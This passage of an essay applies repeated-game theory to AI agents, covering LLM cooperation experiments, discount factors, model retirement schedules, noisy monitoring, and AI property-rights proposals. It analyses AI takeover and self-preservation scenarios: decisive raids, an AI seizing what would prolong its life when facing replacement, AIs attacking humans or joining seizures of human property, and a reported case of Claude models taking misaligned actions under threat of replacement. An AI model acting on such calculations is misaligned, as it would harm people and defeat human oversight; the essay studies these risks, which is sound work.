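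The agents may have considered future rounds and still defected. A patient player should also defect if it expects its partner to defect, or to cooperate no matter what. A player like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost never retaliates, would give a self-interested partner no reason to cooperate.

### Planning and memory

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) gives conditions under which agents settle into stable play without special training. The agents must learn to predict how the others will play along the path the game actually takes, and their own plans must eventually be close to the best responses to those predictions. If some technical conditions also hold, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there. But Kang takes each agent's discount factor as given, and constant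 defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Kang also tested two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. The game lasted at least 200 rounds, after which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. Kang prompted each copy to expect a cooperative partner that would punish exploitation for three rounds and then forgive it. Even so, the model never cooperated in the final rounds Kang examined, either when it chose its moves directly, with its usual reasoning switched off, or when it predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own.

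A third procedure produced cooperation 99.5 per cent of the time. The model identified the strategy its partner seemed to be using, then a separate program simulated different plans against that strategy and chose the best. This shows that calculating future payoffs can sustain cooperation but, since the program did the planning, not that the model does the calculation by itself.

To isolate the effect of future rounds, Kang's design adds a matched game with a known last round. If a procedure cooperated just as much there, the uncertain future could not explain its cooperation. Kang suggests that this control last two rounds for the prisoner's dilemma, based on the lowest continuation probability that can sustain cooperation, but the main game lasts 203 rounds on average. A control known to end after 203 rounds would be a closer match.

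Cooperation can also collapse when the chance of future rounds stays the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a stated chance of about 99 per cent that another round would follow each one. They varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see eighty. Five of the other models cooperated almost perfectly in that game regardless of how much history they could see.

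Cooperation fell mostly because of what the history contained, rather than its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept eighty rounds visible but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. A calculating agent might also cooperate less after many defections, since a partner that has often defected will probably defect again. But it should also consider the value of restoring peace. In the raid game with a 99 per cent continuation probability, refraining once against a hostile neighbour loses the agent 2 units, while restoring peace gains it 396, so refraining is worthwhile even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of restoring peace.

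Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. With eighty rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. This could mean that looking ahead supports cooperation, but 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. More reasoning didn't always increase cooperation. In one game, also with eighty rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning may have led it to focus more on past defections.

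### Calculation, imitation or niceness

These results suggest three explanations for cooperation between models. A model may calculate that future losses outweigh the present gain. It may imitate how people play familiar games, having been trained on text that includes decades of research about them. Or its developers may have trained it to be considerate, and this may carry over to games. The explanations lead to different predictions about raids.

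| | The raid pays despite retaliation | The situation is unfamiliar | Nobody would discover the raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculation** | Raids | Follows the payoffs, as it would anywhere | Raids |
| **Imitation** | Does what players usually do in games that look similar | Depends on which familiar game comes to mind | Depends on the same resemblance |
| **Trained niceness** | Refrains | Refrains if it recognises the raid as harmful | Refrains, unless it learned only to look considerate |

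The short games in the tournaments come closest to a raid that is worthwhile despite retaliation. In these games, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected, which suggests calculation, while GPT-4o-mini did not, which suggests niceness or habit. Niceness could also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated when there was no chance of another round, but not why it cooperated much less when the same game was known to last one round. In CoopEval, the newer models were told to maximise their own points and nearly always defected in single rounds, so any niceness they had did not outweigh that instruction.

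Imitation could also explain Gemini's behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the random endings and varied opponents made it hard for models to rely on memorised answers. But they used the classic payoffs, and defecting when a game is probably about to end is standard textbook advice. A model could recall that advice without using the payoffs to work out what to do. A sharp switch between cooperation and defection at the predicted probability, in a game with unusual payoffs, would be better evidence of calculation.

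Unfamiliar games help to show whether the models are responding to future rounds or imitating their training text, though the evidence is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is simple or common in their training text. But the models did much worse in the public goods game, which is also widely known. They did best in a version of the trust game that the researchers believe nobody had tried on AI agents before. The models also cooperated without seeing the names of the games or actions, so any imitation can't depend solely on recognising those names.

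A raid that goes undiscovered can't be punished, however long the future is. In the raid game with a 90 per cent continuation probability, a single raid gains 4 units and, if grim trigger follows, loses 36. Raiding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below 11 per cent. The closest test so far is the condition in which Liu and colleagues hid all past moves, so that neither player could see a defection afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was between 3 and 82 per cent, compared with at least 99 per cent for every model when one past round was visible. Models that calculate future payoffs would be expected to cooperate less when moves are hidden, but models that imitate their partners could be discouraged just as much, because hiding the history also removed all evidence of a partner's good behaviour.

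No single explanation fits all the models. Calculation best explains how Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in ways that had little to do with the prospect of future rounds. Zheng and colleagues attribute such differences to how developers train each family of models.

Competition may also remove agents that cooperate regardless of the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini died out in the tournament with the shortest games. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to better-scoring models. The more cooperative models disappeared when the game was not repeated, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the average payoff rose from 1.77 to 1.98, almost full cooperation. If users choose agents by their results, the surviving agents may respect each other's holdings only where doing so improves their own results.

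### Games about taking

Most of these games are prisoner's dilemmas or similar games, in which defection is a weak proxy for a raid. A player that defects gets a higher score, but it doesn't take a store of goods that its partner could have guarded, and its partner can still defect in the next round. A model might defect because it sees this as a legitimate move in a puzzle, yet refuse to take another agent's processors, or it might cooperate in the game and still take them.

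The trust game in CoopEval comes closest to a dispute over holdings. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns or keep them all. Sharing gives each player 10 points, while keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor nothing. But Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability only in the prisoner's dilemma, and none of the five studies varied it in a game about taking.

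A good first test would be McBride and Skaperdas's contest, in which students could split a prize each round or fight once for all of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a longer future favours cooperation, which textbooks also recommend, so it is hard to tell whether a model is calculating or imitating. In the contest, a longer future favours fighting, so a calculating model should start to fight once the chance of another round exceeds one-third. A model that has learned to cooperate in long games should settle more often as the chance rises, and a considerate one should settle whatever the chance is.

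## Whether patience or circumstances decide the outcome

The models in these experiments were told how likely another round was. Agents outside a laboratory have to estimate that likelihood from how often they meet and how soon an operator may replace one of them. Growth also matters, because agents have more to lose by breaking the peace if later rounds will be worth more.

### Putting patience and circumstances together

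The effective discount factor combines these circumstances with time preference:

δ = exp(−(ρ + h − g)Δ).

Here ρ is the agent's yearly discount rate, h is the yearly rate at which the relationship ends, g is the yearly growth of what is at stake, and Δ is the time between dealings in years. If h is constant, the relationship lasts 1/h years on average. The weight on the next round's payoff is the product of three factors: exp(−ρΔ) for delay, exp(−hΔ) for the probability that the relationship lasts until then, and exp(gΔ) for growth.

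Grim trigger can keep the peace in the raid game if the factor is at least 0.5. Suppose that both agents discount at 5 per cent a year, close to the rates that EconEvals measured for many models, and that the stakes don't grow. The table shows the factor if the relationship never ends, and if an agent expects to be replaced after six months on average (h = 2).

| Time between dealings | No risk of ending | Replacement after six months on average |
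|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Month | 0.996 | 0.84 |
| Quarter | 0.988 | 0.60 |
| Year | 0.951 | 0.13 |

If their relationship had no risk of ending, the agents could meet once every thirteen years and still keep the peace. If agents can be replaced, they have to meet at least about every four months, and removing their time preference altogether would extend that limit by only three days. If they meet monthly and nothing else threatens the relationship, time preference would break the peace only at a discount rate above about 830 per cent a year. The most and least patient models in EconEvals would both have monthly discount factors above 0.99. Among such models, differences in patience would matter much less than how long they run and how often they meet.

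The relationship ends when either agent is replaced, so their risks of replacement add together. If each expects to be replaced after six months on average, h is 4, the monthly factor falls to 0.71, and the longest gap that can sustain peace is about two months.

Growth has the opposite effect. With one agent facing replacement and stakes that grow at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, the monthly factor rises from 0.84 to 0.92 and the yearly factor from 0.13 to 0.35. At a growth rate of 300 per cent, the factor exceeds 1 and the formula fails, because the sum of the later payoffs is infinite and would outweigh any gain from a raid. Real growth does not continue for ever, so one would have to estimate when it will slow down and add up the payoffs year by year. The formula also assumes that growth raises the loot and the value of peace equally, and it leaves out the possibility that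 growth funds arms or a decisive raid.

It also needs a single discount rate, which a hyperbolic discounter doesn't have. And if an agent's time horizon ends with its task, later rounds have no weight, whatever the values of ρ and h.

### How long models last

Providers usually withdraw their main models a little over a year after release. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about fourteen months before it retired on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 will retire in January 2027 at about the same age. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, each about sixteen months after release. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put recent lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, which looks too short for these models. But an agent that first encounters a model at a random point in a fourteen-month life can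 expect it to last only another seven months, so six months is close to the average time remaining.

Some agents will change models sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, though developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date. If an operator always switched to the newest version, and versions lasted seven weeks on average, the monthly factor would be about 0.54, barely enough for peace. By contrast, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) treats open-weight models as having no retirement date, since anyone with a copy can keep running them.

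Providers announce retirement dates in advance, so retirement also differs from the constant risk in the formula. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally gives six months for generally available ones. Because grim trigger fails once both agents know which round is last, 60 days' notice leaves about two monthly rounds unprotected. Peace can still hold before the announcement, but h should then measure how soon notice is likely to come.

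### Valuing a successor

Replacement need not make later payoffs worthless to an agent if it cares what happens to its successor. Suppose each model gives its successor's payoffs a weight w relative to its own. Replacement then reduces the weight of later payoffs to w times what it was, instead of to zero, and the formula becomes

δ = exp(−(ρ + (1 − w)h − g)Δ).

If agents deal with each other once a year and are replaced every six months on average, and there is no growth, the factor is 0.13 when w is 0, 0.35 when w is 0.5, and 0.78 when w is 0.9. Peace requires a w of at least 0.68, which means the agent must value its successor about two-thirds as much as itself.

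The successor must also take over the relationship. Kim studied changes to software whose models had been retired and found that, of the changes that named a new model, only 8 per cent switched to another provider. Most kept the same provider and typically moved to the recommended successor. An application's accounts and tools can therefore outlast its model, and other agents may keep dealing with what looks like the same party.

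If other agents hold the successor responsible for what the old model did, an announced retirement is no longer the last round. An agent that values its successor's gains and losses at half its own, and raids just before it retires, gains 4 units but expects its successor to lose 4 in each later round, which it counts as a loss of 2. Three rounds of punishment are enough to deter it at any ordinary discount rate. But if others give the successor a fresh start, the agent can raid in its last round and leave the loot to its successor, so caring about the successor would encourage the raid.

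What counts as a successor is also unclear. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) offers models several possible identities: a running process with its accumulated context, a series of models across versions, or a model together with its tools. It also asks them to choose between successors that keep their preferences and successors that don't. An agent that identifies with its running process might expect to end within hours, while one that identifies with its model series might foresee no end, although both face the same retirement date.

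Some evidence suggests that models don't always treat an updated version as a continuation of themselves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in tests, some Claude models were motivated to take misaligned actions when they faced possible replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. They may have expected the new version to have different goals, or may have been imitating stories about machines that resist being switched off.

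Such behaviour exposes another weakness of the formula, which assumes that an agent cannot change h. In the earlier example of a decisive raid, if rounds are yearly and an agent is replaced after six months on average, peace is worth 11.5 units and the strike, with its 60 per cent chance of success, is worth only 7.4. The prospect of replacement therefore discourages the strike. But if success also ended the risk of replacement, the strike would be worth 216, and even a one-in-twenty chance of success would make it better than peace. An agent that expects to be replaced soon can therefore have a strong reason to seize whatever would prolong its life.

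Preserving a retired model could weaken that reason. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the trained parameters) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and that it hopes to make past models available again. An agent that expected to return in ten years, and discounted at 5 per cent a year, would give payoffs on its return 61 per cent of their full weight. This would support peace only if the agent's holdings and reputation were still there when it came back.

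### Frequent dealings and noisy evidence

In the formula, meeting twice as often has the same effect as halving ρ, h and g. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that the formula treats as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. These changes have the same effect if each party can see exactly what the other has done, but different effects if the evidence is noisy.

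Suppose two agents share a store of computing time and neither can see what the other takes. They see only a meter, which also moves at random. They check it once a quarter and fight if it is at least two standard deviations low, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the random movement over a quarter. An agent that cheats by taking too much for the whole quarter lowers the reading by two standard deviations, so they fight half the time. If both are honest, they still fight 2.3 per cent of the time. Cheating therefore raises the risk of a fight by about 48 percentage points. Suppose this is just enough to deter it.

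Suppose the agents can change what they take, and respond to the meter, every week. A week of cheating gains a thirteenth as much, so deterring it requires raising the risk of a fight by only a thirteenth as much, or 3.7 percentage points. But cheating is harder to detect over a week, because the amount taken shrinks in proportion to the time, while the random movement in the meter shrinks only with the square root of the time. A week of cheating lowers the reading by only 0.55 of a weekly standard deviation. The table shows how often honest agents would fight if each test deterred cheating equally well and every fight caused the same loss.

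| Time between checks | Effect of cheating, in standard deviations | False alarms per check | Chance of a false alarm within a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Week | 0.55 | 1.4% | 17% |
| Day | 0.21 | 0.7% | 47% |
| Hour | 0.04 | 0.15% | 96% |

Checking every hour would thus start a fight in nearly every quarter, even if nobody cheated. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a general version of this for two firms that want to keep prices high by restricting output. The firms see only a noisy market price, which depends on their total output. As the time between their decisions shrinks towards zero, false alarms use up all the gains from cooperation.

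Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why the firms can't avoid this by acting every day but judging each other once a quarter. A firm that sees a good price early in the quarter can overproduce later with little risk of punishment. If the early price is bad, each firm expects the other to share the cost of correcting it, so both have more reason to overproduce from the start.

Their numerical example uses a yearly interest rate of 10 per cent. Sharing a monopoly's profit equally would give each firm 12.5 per cent more than competition does, but firms that act 100 times a year can gain at most 1.5 per cent. Acting too rarely also reduces the gain, because a cheat then has longer to profit before anyone responds, so an intermediate frequency is best. Lower interest rates help at any fixed frequency. As the rate approaches zero, full cooperation becomes possible, because patient firms have more to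 lose from a price war and can reserve it for extreme readings that rarely occur by chance.

In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment that varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly helps players cooperate when they can see each other's choices, but it no longer helped when price information was noisy.

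A cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, ran into a similar problem. It first policed itself by watching the market price, but when the price fell, nobody could prove who was responsible. The members then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Agents that share a pool of resources could also keep monthly records of who took what.

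Noise is less of a problem when raids leave sudden traces. If a lock breaks once a year by accident and twelve times a year when a neighbour is raiding, a broken lock on any given day is about twelve times as likely with a raider next door, and checking more often doesn't weaken that evidence. It is harder to detect cheating when the only evidence is a delivery that comes twelve times a year from an honest partner and once a year from a dishonest one. The chance of a day without a delivery is 97 per cent with the honest partner and 99.7 per cent with the dishonest one, so such a day reveals almost nothing. Pearce and colleagues found the same contrast: with very frequent actions, limited cooperation can survive if the signals are evidence of cheating, but not if they are evidence of cooperation. Discrete possessions, such as a machine in a locked room, should therefore be easier to protect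 this way than a share of a common pool.

### Patience and the size of the population

Wolitzky points out that if everyone could see everything, trigger strategies would require the same patience in a group of any size. In a large population, however, information about each member is usually scarce.

Suppose an inspector can check K of N agents each round, chosen at random. A raid gains 4 units, and an agent caught raiding loses 4 in every later round because the others stop cooperating with it. Raiding is unprofitable if

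δ/(1 − δ) ≥ N/K.

Suppose agents deal monthly, discount at 5 per cent a year and face no risk of replacement. Their monthly discount factor is 0.9958, and one check a month can restrain a population of about 240. If agents are replaced after six months on average, one check a month can restrain only five. For a population of 10,000, one check a month is enough only if the discount rate ρ and the replacement rate h add up to less than 0.12 per cent a year. Even agents with no time preference would then need relationships that last more than 800 years on average.

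Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved a more general result for N agents with discount factor δ, when K bits of information about the whole population become available each round. If the evidence about each agent is always somewhat noisy and (1 − δ)N/K is large enough, agents behave almost as if only the present round mattered. A discount factor of 0.99 may therefore be high for two neighbours but far too low for a million agents that see only one shared signal. The required discount factor need not rise with the population if the number of useful records grows too, as in a rating system that covers every member.

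Punishing everyone for one agent's raid is much less effective. In a large population, a single raid is very unlikely to push the total over the line that triggers punishment, so each agent has little reason to hold back. Wolitzky and Sugaya find that when evidence is noisy, 1 − δ must shrink almost exponentially as the population grows. As a rough guide, going from 10 agents to 20 would require it to shrink by a factor of about 22,000.

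Agents that meet at random and don't know each other's identities could use contagion, which is grim trigger spread across a population. Any agent that is raided starts raiding everyone it meets. The number of raiders roughly doubles each round at first, so raiding reaches most of a population of 1,000 in about ten rounds and most of a million in about twenty. If agents deal monthly and face no risk of replacement, losses twenty rounds away still have a weight of 0.92, compared with 0.03 if agents are replaced after six months on average.

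Contagion is also fragile, because one faulty agent that always raids could set off raiding across the whole population. Wolitzky argues that if a few agents might be irrational, the others need to punish particular offenders, which requires good information about who did what.

Ratings can provide that information, but people have found ways to distort them. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, some sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who had complained about them, and in 2008 the site stopped letting sellers rate buyers negatively. A raider may also return under a new name, so no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a remedy in which new members must first accept worse terms.

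In the raid game, a newcomer could serve the penalty described earlier for offenders, letting an established agent raid it for one round. As before, this deters raids at discount factors of two-thirds or more. But if every new model counts as a newcomer, frequent replacement makes this remedy wasteful. If agents deal monthly and are replaced after six months on average, they would spend about one round in six serving the penalty. Each penalty would waste 2 units overall, since the established agent gains only 4 of the 6 units that the newcomer loses.

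### Punishment by the community or by specialists

A population could instead let some of its members specialise in punishing raiders. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) compares this with punishment by the whole community. Its model has no outside authority, so the specialists need their own reason to take on the burden of punishing. In each round, the other agents first decide how much to cooperate, and the specialists then decide whom to punish.

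Because punishment comes in the same round as the offence, it can restrain even a completely impatient agent. If a raid gains 4 units and a specialist will immediately impose a loss of 5, nobody has to care about later rounds to be deterred. The specialist does have to care. Suppose punishing a raider costs it 3 units, and it receives 2 units a round from the cooperation of the others, who would stop cooperating for good if it ever failed to act. It will do its job if

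2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. If the specialist expects replacement after six months on average, monthly rounds meet this requirement easily, but quarterly rounds just miss it.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if specialists can punish raiders effectively, adding a boycott by everyone else lowers the maximum cooperation the population can sustain. A general breakdown of cooperation after each raid would hurt the specialist as well, leaving it with less to lose by refusing to act. With a discount factor of 0.84, the specialist in the example would spend up to 10.5 units on punishing a raider if cooperation resumed immediately afterwards, but only 4.4 if the others stopped cooperating for five rounds whatever the specialist did.

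The best arrangement in their basic model is therefore for specialists to punish each offence once, as harshly as they are willing to, after which everyone cooperates again. The wider community stops cooperating only if a specialist fails to punish. If specialists can't punish effectively enough, it is better for the community to punish offenders too. The offender might have to contribute more than others in the next round, or the others might exclude it from the benefits of cooperation.

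Using specialists also makes an accident less likely to start a collapse. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that an agent raids by mistake, and a 1 per cent chance that the specialist then fails to respond. Under contagion, the mistaken raid alone starts a collapse, so the risk is 1 in 100 each round. With specialists, a collapse requires both mistakes, so the risk falls to 1 in 10,000.

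These results assume that everyone can see what everyone else does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend them to some cases with less information, such as when specialists know more than the agents they protect. But a specialist that can punish raiders can also rob the other agents, and the model does not include that choice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this problem resembles getting specialists to choose the right level of punishment. If so, the fear of losing everyone's cooperation would have to deter specialists from both robbing and choosing the wrong level of punishment.

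## Proposals to give AIs property, and what they assume about patience

If the law let AIs own property, those living among people could rely on an existing authority to punish raiders, instead of on specialists of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. They expect the gains from trade to keep AIs and people from attacking each other. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects AIs that own property to respect everyone else's for fear of losing their own. Courts could not stop an AI strong enough to overthrow them, so both proposals depend on the prospect of later losses to deter an attack.

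### One attack or many small trades

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people face AIs that are roughly as capable as they are and whose goals partly conflict with theirs. Under present law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it, and the government would probably help the company if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people permanently before they can act, and people have a similar reason to strike first. The table shows what one side gets.

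| | The other side leaves it alone | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **It leaves the other side alone** | 3,000 | 0 |
| **It attacks** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like a single round of the raid game, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. The prospect of later rounds can't deter them, because an attack is a decisive raid, which ends the game.

Contracts give the two sides a reason to keep dealing with each other. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce such a contract because the court would still exist after a breach, but nobody could enforce a promise not to overthrow the courts. In the model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, far less than the 5,000 units a successful attack would bring. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001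 units.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AXRP podcast interview, Filan suggests that reputation might support this kind of trade without new rights. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies of strangers also need law. Without property rights, an AI's owner could also take whatever the AI earned.

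### How patient the two sides must be

In the total of 5,001, the last trade counts as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would in general "simply mean more iterations were required". That is true only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Exceeding 5,000 takes 1,824 trades if δ is 0.9999 and 3,583 if it is 0.9995. At 0.999, no number of trades is enough, because even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

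This requirement is stricter when the two sides trade less often. If they trade once a day, a factor of 0.9994 corresponds to a discount rate of 22 per cent a year, and all 16 models in EconEvals would qualify. If they trade once a week, it corresponds to 3.1 per cent, and none would. Salib and Goldstein call their payoffs schematic, but the same rule holds for other numbers. A year's gains from trade, divided by the prize for attacking, must be greater than the yearly discount rate. In this example, a year of daily trades brings in 1,095 units, or 22 per cent of the 5,000-unit prize.

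The risk that trade will end has the same effect as time preference, because both lower the effective discount factor. An AI that expected to be replaced after six months on average would do better to attack even if it had no time preference. Daily trade would have to last more than four and a half years on average to be worth more than the attack. Legal rights could also reduce this risk if the right to sue made people less willing to switch AIs off.

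Even if both sides are patient enough, attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore call the new game a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for everyone, but only if each side trusts the other to cooperate. The next table assumes daily trade with a partner that will either trade permanently or attack immediately.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of trading for good | Chance of a trading partner needed |
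|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109,500 | 1% |
| 5% | 21,900 | 6% |
| 11.4% | 9,600 | 18% |
| 20% | 5,480 | 68% |
| 50% | 2,190 | Attacking is always better |

Salib and Goldstein expect people and AIs to settle on cooperation because both gain far more from it than from conflict. That is reasonable at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but much less so at 20 per cent. They also suggest granting AIs rights early, before they are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade. People have to be patient as well, since even a patient AI would do better to attack first if it expected them to attack.

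### What an attacker would win

Patience favours peace in this model partly because of how the attacker collects its prize. It gets 5,000 units once, while trade goes on paying. But an attacker would also seize computers, land and power stations, which would go on producing. Suppose an attack did 1,000 units of damage to the attacker and then brought it 4 units a day, compared with 3 from trade. Attacking would then be better if

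1/(1 − δ) > 1,000,

which requires a daily discount factor above 0.999, or a discount rate below about 37 per cent a year. With these payoffs, patient AIs would attack and impatient ones would trade.

Salib and Goldstein's case requires people to be worth more to AIs as trading partners than the resources people use. They argue that this could remain true even if AIs became better than people at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If the AI were short of energy instead, the argument could fail, because people need energy to live.

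Filan objects that wages could fall below what people need to survive, or that a far more intelligent AI might find it too much trouble to explain a job to a person. Salib agrees that either could happen, but says that people and AIs only need to believe that worthwhile trade might continue indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could attack with almost no loss to itself, if people had nothing useful to offer it.

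Commenters on an effective altruism forum discussed the opposite danger, that people might pass a law to confiscate the AIs' wealth once there was enough of it. One answer was that, after enough rounds, trade would have made people so much richer that confiscation would defeat itself. But people would keep what they had already gained, so only the prospect of losing future trade could deter them. If people discount at 5 per cent a year, future daily trade is worth 21,900 units to them. An AI that saved all its earnings would have that much after twenty years, and from then on people would gain more from confiscation than from continued trade. To prevent this, trade would have to grow along with the AI's savings. The same calculation applies to an AI that could seize what people had saved.

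### If one side can see the end coming

Cooperation through trade, like grim trigger, fails if both sides know which round is last, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in another footnote that the number of rounds must not be fixed. Yet their appendix presents a game of exactly three rounds in which both sides cooperate. Trade adds 4 units per round, or 12 over the game. A side that attacks alone finishes with 10, and if both attack, each finishes with 2.

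Cooperation survives in the appendix because an attacker loses its earlier earnings. If it kept them, attacking in the third round would leave it with 18 units instead of 12. Both sides would then attack in that round, so neither would have a reason to wait until then. The appendix would be a better guide if war destroyed the attacker's savings along with everything else.

Filan also points out that AIs may improve faster than people, and that each trade could make an AI better at war. People might therefore start a preventive war, and an AI that foresaw this might attack even sooner. Salib says he is "medium worried" about this. He accepts that if worthwhile trade were predictably going to end soon, the conflict would probably start today, but he thinks an end two million years away might not matter. He adds that countries usually behave as if they will keep dealing with each other indefinitely.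 For example, the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead.

An AI that is getting stronger may also have a reason to delay an attack. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of winning 5,000 units if it attacks today, and a 90 per cent chance if it waits five years. It should wait if it discounts at less than about 12 per cent a year, even if it earns nothing from trade in the meantime. An AI that trades honestly for years could therefore still be planning to attack.

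Salib and Goldstein concede that rights might in some cases only delay a conflict and make it worse for people. To prevent this, they would make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest that people strengthen their defences, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. Such defences would make an attack less rewarding however patient the AIs were.

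### Property as a convention nobody wants to weaken

Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to leave people's investments alone even if they had no use for human labour and people lived entirely off those investments. Assadi treats secure property as a convention that every owner relies on, like the rule that whoever holds a thing keeps it. Anyone who breaks the convention makes their own property less safe. Even if nobody takes that property, there will be less for them to buy, because others will stop working and investing if they expect to lose the proceeds.

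Assadi argues that the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars, mainly because each would then wonder which state was next. They could change the law and would easily win a war. Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output collapsed after the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

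Assadi considers three ways AIs might replace the convention with one that leaves people out. First, a single AI could become so powerful that it needed nobody else's cooperation. Assadi thinks this would probably require AI to improve its own software very quickly without new chips or outside data, and puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent.

Second, AIs might become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rules. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can hide what they know or be unable to make binding commitments, and AIs would find it hard to check each other's intentions by inspecting neural networks that nobody fully understands.

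Third, AIs might decide that only AIs can own things. Assadi thinks this is more likely if people deny AIs property, because that would give them a common grievance. If AIs join the economy gradually, some will work and invest alongside people, and the line between AIs and humans will be only one of many possible divisions. Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that may have benefited the people who carried it out is the British conquest of Tasmania. There, two societies with very different technology met suddenly, with no shared legal system to preserve.

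### Who might be next

Assadi's argument also assumes that AIs care about what they will own later. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objects that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so useful AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi answers that newer models will eventually make today's useful AIs obsolete too. If those AIs have helped set the precedent that anyone who produces nothing can lose everything, they will then be in the same position as the humans they robbed. AIs might also want to stop working one day and live on their savings, though Assadi doesn't rest the argument on this.

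Suppose an AI earns 10 units a year from its holdings and could earn another 5 from a share of what people own. If it leaves people alone, it gets 10 a year indefinitely. If it joins in robbing them, it gets 15 a year until it becomes obsolete and then loses everything. Its choice depends on its discount rate and on how long it expects to remain useful.

| Years until the AI is obsolete | Seizure pays at a discount rate above |
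|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 2.2% |

An AI that expects to become obsolete soon has more reason to protect the convention, so rapid progress from one model to the next strengthens this part of the argument. But this holds only if the AI cares about what it owns after its working life. If its time horizon ends with its task or its retirement, it loses nothing it values and will join the seizure. Assadi told Filan that only AIs with lasting goals should have property, and that giving it to Claude Opus 4.5 would make little sense. The proposal therefore assumes long-term goals, which training may or may not produce.

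Patience alone won't keep an AI from joining a seizure of human property if it doubts that its own property will be taken next. In this example, even an AI that doesn't discount at all would join if it put its chance of losing everything below one-third. An AI that discounts at 5 per cent and has ten useful years left would join unless it put that chance at 55 per cent or more. A seizure would therefore tempt even patient AIs if they all expected it to take only humans' property.

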